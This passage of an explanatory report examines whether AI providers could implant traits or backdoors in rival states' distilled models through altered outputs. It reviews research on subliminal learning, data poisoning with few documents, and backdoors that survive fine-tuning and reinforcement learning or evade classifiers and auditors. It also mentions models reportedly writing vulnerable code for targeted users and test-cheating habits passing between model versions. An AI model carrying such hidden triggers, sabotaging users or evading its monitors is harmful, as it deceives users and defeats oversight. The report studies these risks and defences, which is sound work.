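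The effects carried over to students from other model families. Syla and Li (2026) explain in their lecture notes, also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, that the researchers had first removed examples directly related to the target behaviour. Filtering by subject therefore didn't prevent the effect. The experiments don't establish how well the selection would work in ordinary distillation, where the student imitates single answers. According to the slides for the paper, such datasets are often less diverse, which may make the selection less effective.

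#### Hitting the wrong target

A student model may also pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. Some students trained on text from a Stalin-loving teacher came to prefer Lenin. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found similar shifts among 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours. Preferences for related items rose together, and an item closely related to the teacher's favourite often gained more than the favourite itself. These students shared a base model with their teacher, which is usually when transfer is strongest.

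The strength of the transferred trait is also hard to predict. When Draganov and colleagues tried 30 public figures, the preference rose for a large share of them, but by very different amounts. Larger students were affected in more cases. *Phantom Transfer* also found that the share of biased examples mattered more than their number: 2,000 in a set of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A distiller would therefore weaken the trait by mixing the text with plenty of clean data.

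*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) examined the effects of the teacher and the text separately in students that learn from a teacher's probabilities. The teacher determined whether the student's behavior got better or worse, and the choice of text determined the size of the change.

### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Dilution protects much less against a plain backdoor, in which the training text openly pairs a trigger with a behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They found that 250 documents were enough for the backdoor to work at every model size, but 100 were not.

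The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning it took no more documents. The 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its 260 billion training tokens. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

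Each of these documents showed both the trigger and the gibberish openly, unlike the training text in the owl experiment. A filter that looked for nonsense might have caught them, though the study didn't test filtering. Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can have. Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor, as it slowly did in a 6.9-billion-weight model that had learned to switch from English to German. How quickly the backdoor faded depended on how the poisoned data had been spread through the earlier training.

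This result differs from the one for *Phantom Transfer*, where the share of biased text was decisive. A likely reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so it doesn't counteract what the student learns from the poisoned documents. A general fondness for Catholicism, by contrast, can be weakened by all the other text about religion in the student's training data.

### Do backdoors survive distillation?

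In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned text contained the trigger. A backdoor is harder to pass on through distillation when the student sees only the backdoored teacher's normal output. If the trigger is a rare phrase, the training text may never contain it, and the student would have nothing to learn the backdoor from. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors for language models don't transfer reliably, even when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers also designed backdoors to survive distillation, and those did transfer.

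Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can pass between models even when the training text contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Their teacher model answered in French whenever the prompt included a woman's name. Student models trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with the women's names that the teacher had learned, and to none with men's names. New women's names triggered the behaviour almost as often. The rate ranged from 15% to 39% across students.

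Those students also learned from the teacher's probabilities. When students trained only on sampled numbers, the researchers needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. The rate peaked at 17% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. All of these students shared their teacher's base model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trait would pass to a foreign distiller's model.

*Phantom Transfer* includes a test across model families. A mention of Ronald Reagan made the students more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped this. Mentioning the United States had some of the same effect, so the trigger was less precise than a password. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite, worked much worse.

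#### Finding a trait after training

A distiller that can't clean the data can still examine the student. In *Phantom Transfer*, asking a student about its favourite things exposed the ordinary version of the trait. A model judge flagged the student as suspicious in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. The same questions worked substantially worse on students with a backdoor, and an automated auditing tool barely distinguished either kind of student from the clean model.

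A distiller could also search the data for a hidden trait before training, without having to guess the trait first. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called SALVE, which searches for an instruction that would explain a set of training examples. SALVE recovered descriptions of the hidden trait from preference data like that used by Aden-Ali and colleagues.

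### Models that give another model's name

The most familiar sign of inheritance outside the laboratory is a model that identifies itself as a competitor's product. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that DeepSeek's V3 model called itself ChatGPT. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer got that answer in five of eight attempts. A year earlier, xAI's model Grok had refused a request and cited OpenAI's policies.

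Such slips are poor evidence of deliberate distillation. xAI said that the web is full of ChatGPT's outputs and that Grok had picked some up by accident. Chatbot answers submitted by paid annotators could have the same effect. A model also has no independent record of who made it. Developers often supply its name in the system prompt, as Alibaba does for Qwen. Without that information, a model may output the assistant name that was most common in its training text.

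A reply may sometimes come from a model other than the student. If Anthropic's account of Moonshot is correct, some of Kimi's customers were reading replies from Claude, and any of those replies that identified the model as Claude would have been accurate. Anyone testing for inheritance should therefore run the published weights directly, so that no one can substitute another model.

A correct name proves little either. The name appears in the transcripts, so a distiller can delete it with a simple search, a method that doesn't work for a subliminal trait. Knowledge of test questions could also pass unnoticed. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) points out that if a teacher has trained on the questions in a public test, its student may score better on that test after learning only from unrelated outputs. The student's developer could then unknowingly report an inflated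 score.

Unplanned subliminal learning is probably most common within a single company. Developers often train a new version of a model on text from an earlier one, and the two may share a base model. A habit such as cheating on tests could then pass from version to version, even if the developer removed every example of it from the data. Dubiński and colleagues raise this concern but say their experiments don't show how much it matters in commercial training.

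## Could a provider implant a trait in a rival state's model?

A provider that can weaken or mark a student might also try to change how it behaves, and a foreign government might later put that student to work. Researchers have tested parts of this idea separately, mostly on small models. For the whole plan to succeed, four premises have to be true:

1. Altered outputs can give a student a behaviour the provider has chosen.
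2. The behaviour survives everything the distiller does to the model afterwards.
3. The altered text reaches the intended model without anyone noticing.
4. The behaviour matters where the state uses the model, and the provider can predict its effect there.

If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the plan would work about one time in four.

### Choosing a behaviour

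*Antidistillation Sampling* states that the loss in antidistillation sampling (ADS) can cover "any student capability" a provider may want to influence. Xu and colleagues go further and write that ADS "implants specific functional biases into a student model". Their own fingerprint is one such bias.

A fingerprint can be detected even when it is extremely faint, because the test adds up the bias over thousands of words. A refusal or a political preference has to show in individual answers, so the change in the student model has to be many times larger.

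Even the faint bias required a large loss in the teacher's accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared 100 students trained on fingerprinted text with 100 trained on ordinary text, at a setting that left the teacher with 67% accuracy on grade-school mathematics. In the most realistic version of the test, the student and the proxy came from different model families and the provider saw only the student's outputs. At a threshold that gave no false alarms, the test detected 55% of the fingerprinted students. A provider could therefore badly damage its own product and still, in nearly half the cases, not change the student enough for a sensitive test to detect.

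This is a good reason to doubt that ADS could implant a useful behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other methods. A fingerprint consists of thousands of arbitrary associations between words, which are hard to learn, whereas a preference is one coherent tendency. The *Phantom Transfer* experiments passed a preference for a politician to student models from other families without using ADS.

Some behaviours also pass through text much more easily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* compared two hidden properties of a teacher: knowledge gained from training for a particular test, and a backdoor that made the teacher refuse requests containing a trigger. The students came from the same model family as the teacher and trained on its answers to general instructions.

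The students learned their teachers' knowledge but not their backdoor. A small Qwen student scored 57.3% on a set of science questions after copying a teacher that had trained on similar questions, and 49.2% after copying one that hadn't. The teachers refused at least 99% of requests containing the backdoor's trigger, but their students refused between 0% and 3%, about the same as untrained copies. The students' refusal rate reached 85.5% when they learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which distillers don't normally see.

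The researchers' explanation is that broad knowledge changes the teacher's word choices almost everywhere, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present. A trait that affects many answers is therefore easier to pass on but also easier to find, while one that stays hidden in ordinary use gives the student little to learn from. A few experiments have passed on hidden traits despite this, including *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, which tested specially built backdoors in four model families. But the attackers in those experiments could anticipate the kind of data the student would train on, whereas a provider usually has to guess how a distiller will select and process its transcripts.

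### Surviving later training

A distiller usually mixes a provider's transcripts into a larger training set, then applies further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and safety training. Each of these steps could remove an implanted trait.

Mixing in unbiased data weakens subliminal traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* replaced some of the 10,000 number lists from an animal-loving teacher model with unbiased ones, and the student's preference for the animal shrank as the share of biased lists fell. Souly and colleagues showed that backdoors that appear openly in the training text resist dilution much better. However, a distiller can search for these backdoors.

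#### Fine-tuning removes more than reinforcement learning

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tracks backdoors in programming agents through a developer's ordinary training. In this scenario, the developer starts from a model that someone else has tampered with, fine-tunes it on clean programming tasks and then applies reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the trigger still worked, in per cent. In the strengthened versions, the researchers had made the backdoor harder to remove before the developer received the model.

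| Model size | Stage | Ordinary backdoor | Strengthened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | After fine-tuning | 8 | 21 |
| 3 billion weights | After reinforcement learning | 7 | 22 |
| 7 billion weights | After fine-tuning | 20 | 74 |
| 7 billion weights | After reinforcement learning | 20 | 76 |
| 30 billion weights | After fine-tuning | 7 | 37 |
| 30 billion weights | After reinforcement learning | 8 | 36 |

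All three ordinary backdoors had worked every time before this training. Fine-tuning did most of the damage, and reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. (Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so a difference of one or two points means little.)

These numbers probably overstate how well a provider that sends only text would do. Zhan and colleagues' attacker prepares the model's weights directly and can check that the backdoor works before releasing it. A provider controls neither the student's weights nor the rest of its training data. However, the student in a distillation campaign may receive altered text throughout fine-tuning, so the clean training that follows may be shorter than in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

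Reinforcement learning can even make a trait stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found that clean reinforcement learning made some dormant backdoors appear in between 40% and 98% of responses to familiar kinds of prompt, up from at most 0.2%. This happened because the hidden behaviour also earned the model more reward. The increase didn't occur when a smaller share of the earlier training data was poisoned.

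In the political case, a trait that makes a model worse at the state's own tasks should weaken if the state uses reinforcement learning on those tasks, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well. If the state trains the model on something else, such as mathematics, the trait may be neither rewarded nor penalized, and so remain.

#### Preference training gives mixed results

Developers also use preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It is a common way to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a state could use it to enforce political rules. Three studies of preference training found conflicting effects on implanted traits.

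- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. This held for models of three sizes.
- In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a Qwen model with 3 billion weights learned a hidden behaviour from poisoned reasoning traces. Preference training on 10,000 examples of mathematical reasoning weakened the behaviour, but it still appeared more than half the time, and the model's ordinary test scores fell too.
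- In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), preference training left a backdoor in command-line agents essentially unchanged. The researchers had planted it in the models' initial training, where poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data. Later reinforcement learning lowered its success rate only modestly, if at all.

The results probably disagree because the training matched the trait more closely in some experiments than in others. The preference data in the first experiment concerned harmful requests, which is where that backdoor acted. Mathematical reasoning and general preferences have less to do with a behaviour planted elsewhere. The stage at which the trait was planted may also matter, since a trait learned in initial training might be harder to remove than one learned later. Distillers normally use transcripts in fine-tuning, so the result for initial training is less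 relevant to them.

If this explanation is right, a Chinese developer's political tuning would be a serious obstacle to implanting a political trait, because it trains the model on approved answers to the same questions the trait is meant to affect. That tuning would do much less to remove a trait unrelated to politics.

### What pre-release tests would catch

China's standard for generative AI services, which took effect on 1 November 2025, suggests what checks a distilled model may face. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, the standard covers 31 safety risks and specifies at least 2,000 test questions, at least 10,000 keywords and a 5% threshold for contaminated training data. The standard is formally "recommended", not mandatory.

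The rules cover both a model's answers and its refusals. An earlier version, also translated by CSET, has separate assessments for each. In its summary of that version, CSET mentions guidance on questions about China's political system and history, and a security assessment of the hardware and software a model depends on. A draft standard for training data would exclude text that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in a bad light, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*.

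Tests like these would probably catch an obvious political trait. If a trait affects one answer in a thousand, at random, a set of 2,000 questions has an 86% chance of producing at least one affected answer, although an examiner would still have to recognise it as odd. At one answer in ten thousand, the chance falls to 18%. If the trait needs a trigger, the test won't find it unless a question contains that trigger, however many questions there are.

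The data rules have a similar weakness, because a keyword filter can remove an essay praising a banned politician but not a preference hidden in unrelated text.

Little public evidence shows how thoroughly companies test their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021. The firm found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results published at or before launch. Companies may have run more tests privately. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have started building a safety benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. A benchmark for those problems wouldn't necessarily test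 for implanted traits.

### Reaching the right model unnoticed

A provider can choose which accounts get altered text, but not which model trains on it, because some distillers share accounts or buy transcripts from resellers. A government might adopt any of these distillers' models, a later version trained on different data, or a model of its own. The provider would have to alter text for many recipients to have a good chance of reaching a model the government uses.

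The distiller may not train on the provider's words at all. Javaheri and colleagues took the short reasoning summaries that Claude, GPT and Gemini models return and had a small Llama model reword them into one style, then expand them into full reasoning. They then trained their student model on the Llama model's text. A trait that depended on the provider's exact word choices would have to survive both rounds of rewriting. Javaheri and colleagues think subtle patterns in text generally break when someone rephrases it. But most of the traits in *Phantom Transfer* survived one round of paraphrasing, though they weakened.

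Whether anyone would notice a planted trait depends on what they look for. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a standard safety classifier, on 409 samples from a run in which the backdoor had become active. It flagged 13 samples, but none of those 13 contained the planted behaviour. Only one of the 22 flags from a language model auditor was correct. Lai and colleagues say a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have caught the behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that poisoned models performed as well as clean ones in capability tests on ordinary prompts, so those tests gave no sign of the backdoor.

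SALVE, which searches for an instruction that would explain the training data, might do better. When its developers diluted the biased number lists, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same concentration as the student began to prefer it. In these tests, SALVE could therefore detect the trait in data biased enough to change the student. The tests covered only four animal preferences in one 7-billion-weight model, and a backdoor might be harder to identify from data that never contains its trigger.

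### Would it matter, and could the provider foresee how?

Chinese state bodies run generative models. The information centre of the Ministry of Water Resources developed one called Shangshan, and the ministry announced the model's approval in August 2026, according to China Daily's *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026). A provider trying to implant a trait in such a model would also need to know whether it descends from one that copied an American provider's model.

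Some of the uses that make people consider implanting a trait are more exposed to it than others. Censorship involves judging large amounts of text, which language models do well, so a distilled model could plausibly play a part. Much of surveillance is recognising faces, vehicles and voices, which specialised models can do without a language model. Administration ranges from drafting letters to deciding on benefits, so the consequences of a trait would depend on the model's task.

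A trait strong enough to matter is likely to be noticed. If a model refused to label posts for a censorship agency, the agency would see the failure on the first day and switch to another model. If the model were only slightly more lenient than its instructions, the agency might not notice the trait, but it might still correct the errors through routine review or lower the threshold for removing a post. The provider couldn't tell which had happened, because it has no access to the agency's records.

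A triggered trait also depends on someone or something putting the trigger into the agency's system. An attacker who can do this repeatedly might accept a backdoor that works 7% of the time. A provider with no access to the system would have to rely on a trigger that appears there by itself, and would have little control over when the behaviour occurred.

Even the content of the trait is hard to control. Preferences shifted in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, and a political implant that shifted in the same way could produce a different opinion from the one the provider chose. An agency would also write its own system prompt, which could weaken the trait, as in the experiments by Nief and colleagues.

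If the distiller published its model's weights, the provider could reduce this uncertainty by downloading the model and checking whether the trait appears under different prompts. But a ministry's own version may have had further training, and the provider couldn't inspect that version.

### Compared with degrading and marking

The three aims of altered outputs place very different demands on a provider.

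| | Degrade | Mark | Implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size needed | Several points of accuracy on the protected task | A shift of a point or two in word choice, added up over thousands of tokens | A clear change in individual answers or actions |
| Knowledge of the student needed | A rough stand-in for the model and the task | Little, though a good proxy helps | Its likely base model, later training, system prompt and place of use |
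| Robustness shown | Often weak against cleaning, retries and reinforcement learning | Survives some further training; dilution and targeted paraphrasing weaken it | Ranges from complete removal to about three-quarters survival, depending on the trait and on who controlled the weights |
| Chance of discovery | High if the distiller tests on clean problems | Low without the key | High for a trait that shows in ordinary use, low for one with an unknown trigger |

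Implanting a trait differs most clearly from the other aims in that it requires knowledge of the student. A provider can weaken a student regardless of who uses it, and can test for a mark whenever the student appears. But an implanted trait has to produce a particular behavior in a setting the provider has probably never seen.

#### No experiment joins the steps

No published experiment has followed a chosen behaviour from a provider's altered text, through a distiller's full training and a state's political tuning, to a measured effect in government use. *Phantom Transfer* provides the closest evidence on passing a trait between unrelated models through ordinary prose, but it stopped after fine-tuning. *Thought-Transfer* included preference training, but only in one small model. Zhan and colleagues covered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but started from weights the attacker had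 prepared. Combining the best result from each study would give a misleading estimate because the studies used different traits and methods.

There is also no publicly documented case of a provider implanting a lasting trait in a rival state's model. The nearest thing is Claude Code's option to insert fake tool definitions, but its apparent purpose was to spoil the training data, and nobody has published evidence that it changed a student model's behaviour. The American agencies' advice on altering responses has a similar aim. A successful covert implant would be unlikely to appear in public records, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

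### What a state can do about it

A state that suspects foreign transcripts can test the finished model, clean it, compare several sources or stop using the transcripts. Testing takes the fewest resources, but a state that doesn't know the trait has to search widely. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) addresses how to discover subliminal traits without being told what they are. According to its review of earlier work, existing ways to prevent such learning require knowing the trait.

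#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that doesn't require the defender to know the backdoor's trigger. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

In 115 experiments with an 8-billion-weight Qwen agent, adding the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some other cases, the original trigger began to set off the defender's behaviour instead of the attacker's. Training the known backdoor away then removed almost all of the original backdoors that remained. In models with two to four hidden backdoors, adding a known one erased only about 36% of the hidden ones.

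The procedure isn't guaranteed to work. Huang and colleagues found signs inside a cleaned model that it still detected the original trigger, although it no longer acted on it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't confirm that the procedure worked. A general preference, such as favouring one politician, has no trigger to unlearn, so these results provide little evidence about removing one.

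#### Comparing several teachers

A distiller who copies several providers can look for what they have in common. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, assume that independent sources teach the same skill but have different side effects. They fine-tune a separate model on each source and then have these models jointly write new training answers. At each position, the simplest version scores a candidate token v as

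s(v) = minᵢ pᵢ(v)

where pᵢ(v) is the probability that the model trained on source i gives the token. The software rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, draws a token and continues. A fresh student trains on the result.

Suppose one source raises the probability of a token from 10% to 50%, and another leaves it at 10%. Averaging the two would give 30%, so half the increase would remain. Taking the minimum gives 10%, which removes the increase, apart from the effect of rescaling.

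In one experiment, a student model learned to end its answers with a joke from two sources, each with a hidden preference for a different animal. With a variant of the rule, the student kept the joke in 86% of its answers, while its preference for the two animals was only about half a percentage point higher than the original model's. In another experiment, the student learned to classify users' requests from four sources, some of which also contained bad medical advice. Even when three of the four contained bad advice, no more than 5% of the student's medical answers were bad.

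The defence requires a distiller to know where its text came from, which is difficult in illicit distillation because the proxy trade is designed to obscure the source. Narang and colleagues warn that one actor can pose as several sources. For example, a distiller that bought transcripts from four resellers might think it had four teachers when all four resellers were passing on Claude's outputs.

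The other weakness is that requiring agreement can remove the skill along with the trait. When Narang and colleagues left the joke out of one of the four sources, requiring all four to agree produced no jokes in 128 answers. Requiring only three to agree brought back 104, but when three sources contained bad medical advice, the looser rule also let through much more of it. A distiller often copies the strongest model because it can do things that others can't. If only one teacher has an ability, requiring agreement will tend to remove it.

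#### Relying on its own data

The surest protection is to keep transcripts from foreign models out of the training data. A state could require this for models used in sensitive work and still allow distilled models elsewhere. The restricted models would be less capable, but the loss may be modest if the state's developers are good at reinforcement learning, judging by Javaheri and colleagues' tests on small models.

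Excluding the transcripts is difficult because text from foreign models can also arrive through the web, annotators or a domestic teacher model. A state would need records of where each dataset and each starting model came from. With those records, it could also train one copy of a model with a suspect source and one without, then compare their behaviour on the tasks it cares about.

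## Should a company or state do it, and what would follow?

Few commentators have argued publicly for or against implanting traits through distillation. Most of the American debate is about how to stop or punish the copying. A proposal in Just Security would use existing legal powers in phases of increasing severity, while Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, preferred stricter export controls on chips. In testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) mentioned Anthropic's leaked code for contaminating copies and Chinese fears of hidden triggers, but took no position on whether a provider should implant anything. The arguments on both sides therefore come mostly from older disputes about stolen technology, cyber operations and sabotage.

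### The case for implanting a trait

One argument for altering outputs is that a provider owes honest answers to its customers but not to someone who tricked it into serving them. A distiller chooses to train on the provider's text, lies about its identity to get it, and uses it for a purpose the terms forbid. It could avoid any implanted trait by not using the text.

The blog Interconnected doubts that anti-distillation policy will keep China behind, but it still defends Anthropic's right to turn distillers away, much as a restaurant may refuse service. That right doesn't extend to implanting a trait in their models, just as a restaurant may not serve a customer spoiled food, especially if the customer plans to share it.

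Calling the copying "theft" also overstates the legal case. American copyright law requires a human author, so model outputs alone don't qualify, and an article in War on the Rocks argued that trade-secret law fits better. Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether the American statutes on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage prohibit adversarial distillation. The practice is also common. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said under questioning that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Getting around access limits by deception is a good reason to ban an account or sue its owner, but a weaker reason to alter outputs in ways that will affect whoever uses the student model later.

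A supporter could also argue that sabotage is much milder than an alternative such as an air strike on a data centre, because altered text doesn't destroy equipment and affects only models whose developers chose to train on it. But a provider can also ban accounts or hide reasoning, and a government can impose sanctions, all without deceiving anyone. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a plan to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, which the US administration shelved to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Someone who favours covert implants has to explain why Beijing would mind them less than a public blacklist, and the only obvious reason is that Beijing wouldn't find out about them.

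The size of the threat matters too. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions. A company or state needs at least as good an answer to justify covert sabotage as it would to justify a new restriction.

#### A model that enforces repression

Some people would consider it legitimate to sabotage a model that a state used to censor posts or track dissidents. If it is right to disable a camera network that police use to hunt peaceful critics, it may also be right to disable the software that reads those critics' messages.

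The evidence linking distilled models to security agencies varies by company. SCSP finds documented state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models but only indirect ties for Moonshot and MiniMax. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a more direct case, in which researchers at Xidian University worked alongside a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a Chinese paramilitary force. They used OpenAI's InstructGPT to greatly improve a model, generating eight responses to each question and correcting the weaker ones by hand. A provider's alterations may not survive this kind of hand correction.

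The phrase "legitimate target" comes from the law of armed conflict, which requires an attacker to distinguish military objects from civilian ones and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. Those rules don't formally apply in peacetime, but they are reasonable tests for an ethical argument. A general-purpose language model is a poor target under both tests, because the same weights may sort police reports in one office and hospital letters in another. Staheli (2026), in testimony to the same commission, described a Chinese data advantage in facial recognition and crowd analysis that serves both commercial and state security purposes. That advantage comes from Chinese data, so tampering with American text would do little to reduce it.

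The argument works best for a trait the provider already trains into its own model. Suppose a provider's model refuses to help identify dissidents, and the provider alters the model's outputs so that a student is more likely to inherit the refusal. This is hard to call sabotage, because the provider could announce it and the distiller would be getting a more faithful copy of the model than it wanted. Making the student write insecure code or misjudge welfare claims is much harder to defend, because it harms people who had no part in the repression and works only if nobody knows.

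### The Farewell Dossier

The best-known precedent for sabotaging stolen technology is a CIA operation of the early 1980s. Weiss, the official who proposed it, describes it in *The Farewell Dossier*. In 1981, KGB colonel Vladimir Vetrov, whom French intelligence called Farewell, supplied 4,000 documents about Soviet efforts to collect Western technology. They named more than 200 KGB officers and listed what the Soviets still wanted. By then the Soviets had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of the items on their lists.

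In January 1982, Weiss suggested to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply some of the missing items in a form that would look genuine on arrival and fail later. Weiss thought this would be "an operation that would succeed even if compromised", because if the Soviets discovered it, they would distrust everything their spies had collected.

According to Weiss, the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI carried out the plan with help from American companies. Altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and flawed turbines ended up on a gas pipeline. Defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, so the operation also affected civilian industry. Weiss writes that it was a great success and that the Soviets never detected it, but he was a participant, and his account contains few details that an outsider could check.

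#### The disputed explosion

The most famous part of the story, that doctored control software caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline, may not be true. Thomas Reed, who had worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, made the claim in a 2004 memoir, as The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported. He wrote that the software was programmed to run normally for a time and then set the pumps and valves to pressures the pipe joints could not withstand.

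The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) retells the story but acknowledges that the archive, which specialises in declassified records, had found no primary data or American government documents on the explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB's office in the region in 1982, told The Moscow Times that the claim was "rubbish". He thought Reed meant an explosion near Tobolsk that April, which a government commission blamed on construction faults. He said nobody was hurt and workers rebuilt the damaged sections in a day.

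The sources don't agree on whether the explosion happened in April, in summer or around Halloween. If it happened in April, the CIA had only about three months after Weiss's meeting with Casey to doctor the software, deliver it and have it fail, which seems too short. Weiss mentions the flawed turbines but no explosion, although secrecy rules may have limited what he could publish. A former KGB officer also had an obvious reason to deny that the CIA had fooled his service. The explosion story therefore remains unproven and shouldn't count as evidence that this kind of sabotage works.

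#### Where the comparison fails

The CIA had a list of what its opponent wanted to acquire and knew which channels the KGB used, but a provider facing a proxy network often doesn't know who will train on its text. The CIA could also design a part to fail in a particular way and test it before delivery, whereas a provider can only push a student model towards a behaviour and hope the behaviour survives later training.

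Weiss's argument that the plan would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it applies only partly to distillation. A distiller who suspected tampering might stop using a provider's outputs, which is what the provider wants. The Soviets' distrust did little harm to American exporters because the collectors were stealing special items that honest buyers never received. But an AI provider sells the same service to millions of customers, who would also start to wonder about its answers.

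The largest difference is that a flawed turbine stays where it was installed, while anyone with enough storage can copy a language model whose weights are public.

### Blowback through published weights

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, so a trait implanted in one would affect far more people than those in a government ministry. If the NSA, CISA and FBI are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, a lasting trait hidden in that data could have passed into K3 and affected its users around the world. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic hid one.

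Chinese models have many foreign users. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, says that they handled 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 and 30% by the end of 2025, and that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. The 30% figure closely matches a result from a 2025 study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In that study, Chinese open models reached nearly 30% of traffic in some weeks but averaged about 13% over the year. If that study is the source, the figure covers only OpenRouter's customers. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since one developer or automated system may download the same model many times.

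Even so, there are enough American users to matter. Lohn told the commission that major American companies use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's parent company. An implanted trait could therefore affect the work American companies most want to protect.

Suppose an agency accounts for 1% of a model's use and a trait affects all users equally. For every affected reply the agency receives, other users receive 99. The provider could try to limit the trait to the agency's work by using a trigger, such as a heading that appears only on its forms, but earlier experiments found that hidden triggers are hard to pass on through ordinary text. A broader trigger, such as any political question in Chinese, would also affect users in Taiwan, Singapore and Chinese communities elsewhere.

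A trait could also spread through models derived from the original. Companies fine-tune open models for their own products, sometimes without naming the original, and use them to write training data for other models. The provider would have no list of these later models. Some would lose the trait, and others might keep it in a changed form.

No one could recall the weights, either. If the provider learned that an American hospital was using an affected model, it could warn the hospital, which would expose the operation, or stay silent and let a danger it had created continue. A government would face the same choice, and its warning might also reveal an intelligence programme.

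#### Blaming the wrong country

Some American officials and researchers are already uneasy about Chinese models. According to OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton found that several Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the prompt described the user as working for the American government. Lohn mentioned a similar result from the security company CrowdStrike, in which a DeepSeek model wrote more vulnerable code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uyghurs.

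Such differences can arise by accident, because a model can pick up associations between groups and behaviour from its training text. But if an American provider had implanted flaws in a Chinese model, an American investigator who found them would probably suspect the Chinese developer. The United States might then impose sanctions over an attack by one of its own companies. The mistake could be hard to correct, because few people would know about the operation and they would have reasons not to speak.

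### People who depend on the model

Sabotaging a model that a state uses can harm people who don't serve the state. If a ministry uses the model to decide welfare claims, an implanted error may deprive a family of money. Damage to a repressive system can also hurt the people it represses. A surveillance model that confuses names may lead police to arrest the wrong person, and a court in an authoritarian country may not correct the mistake.

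Altered text would reach some bystanders even earlier. According to Uren, customers who buy Claude through Chinese proxy services include students, professors, software developers and hobbyists, and they may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. A provider that wanted to plant a trait through resold logs of their conversations would have to send them the altered text first. Most of them are breaking the provider's rules on location, but that hardly justifies using them to pass on altered text without their knowledge.

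If one company admitted to implanting traits in a foreign government's model, customers would suspect other providers too. Rivals could promise never to do the same, but a customer in Germany or Brazil would have little way to check, because they can't see how an American model was trained or whether a particular answer has been altered. Foreign governments would have a stronger reason to prefer models whose weights they can examine, many of which are Chinese.

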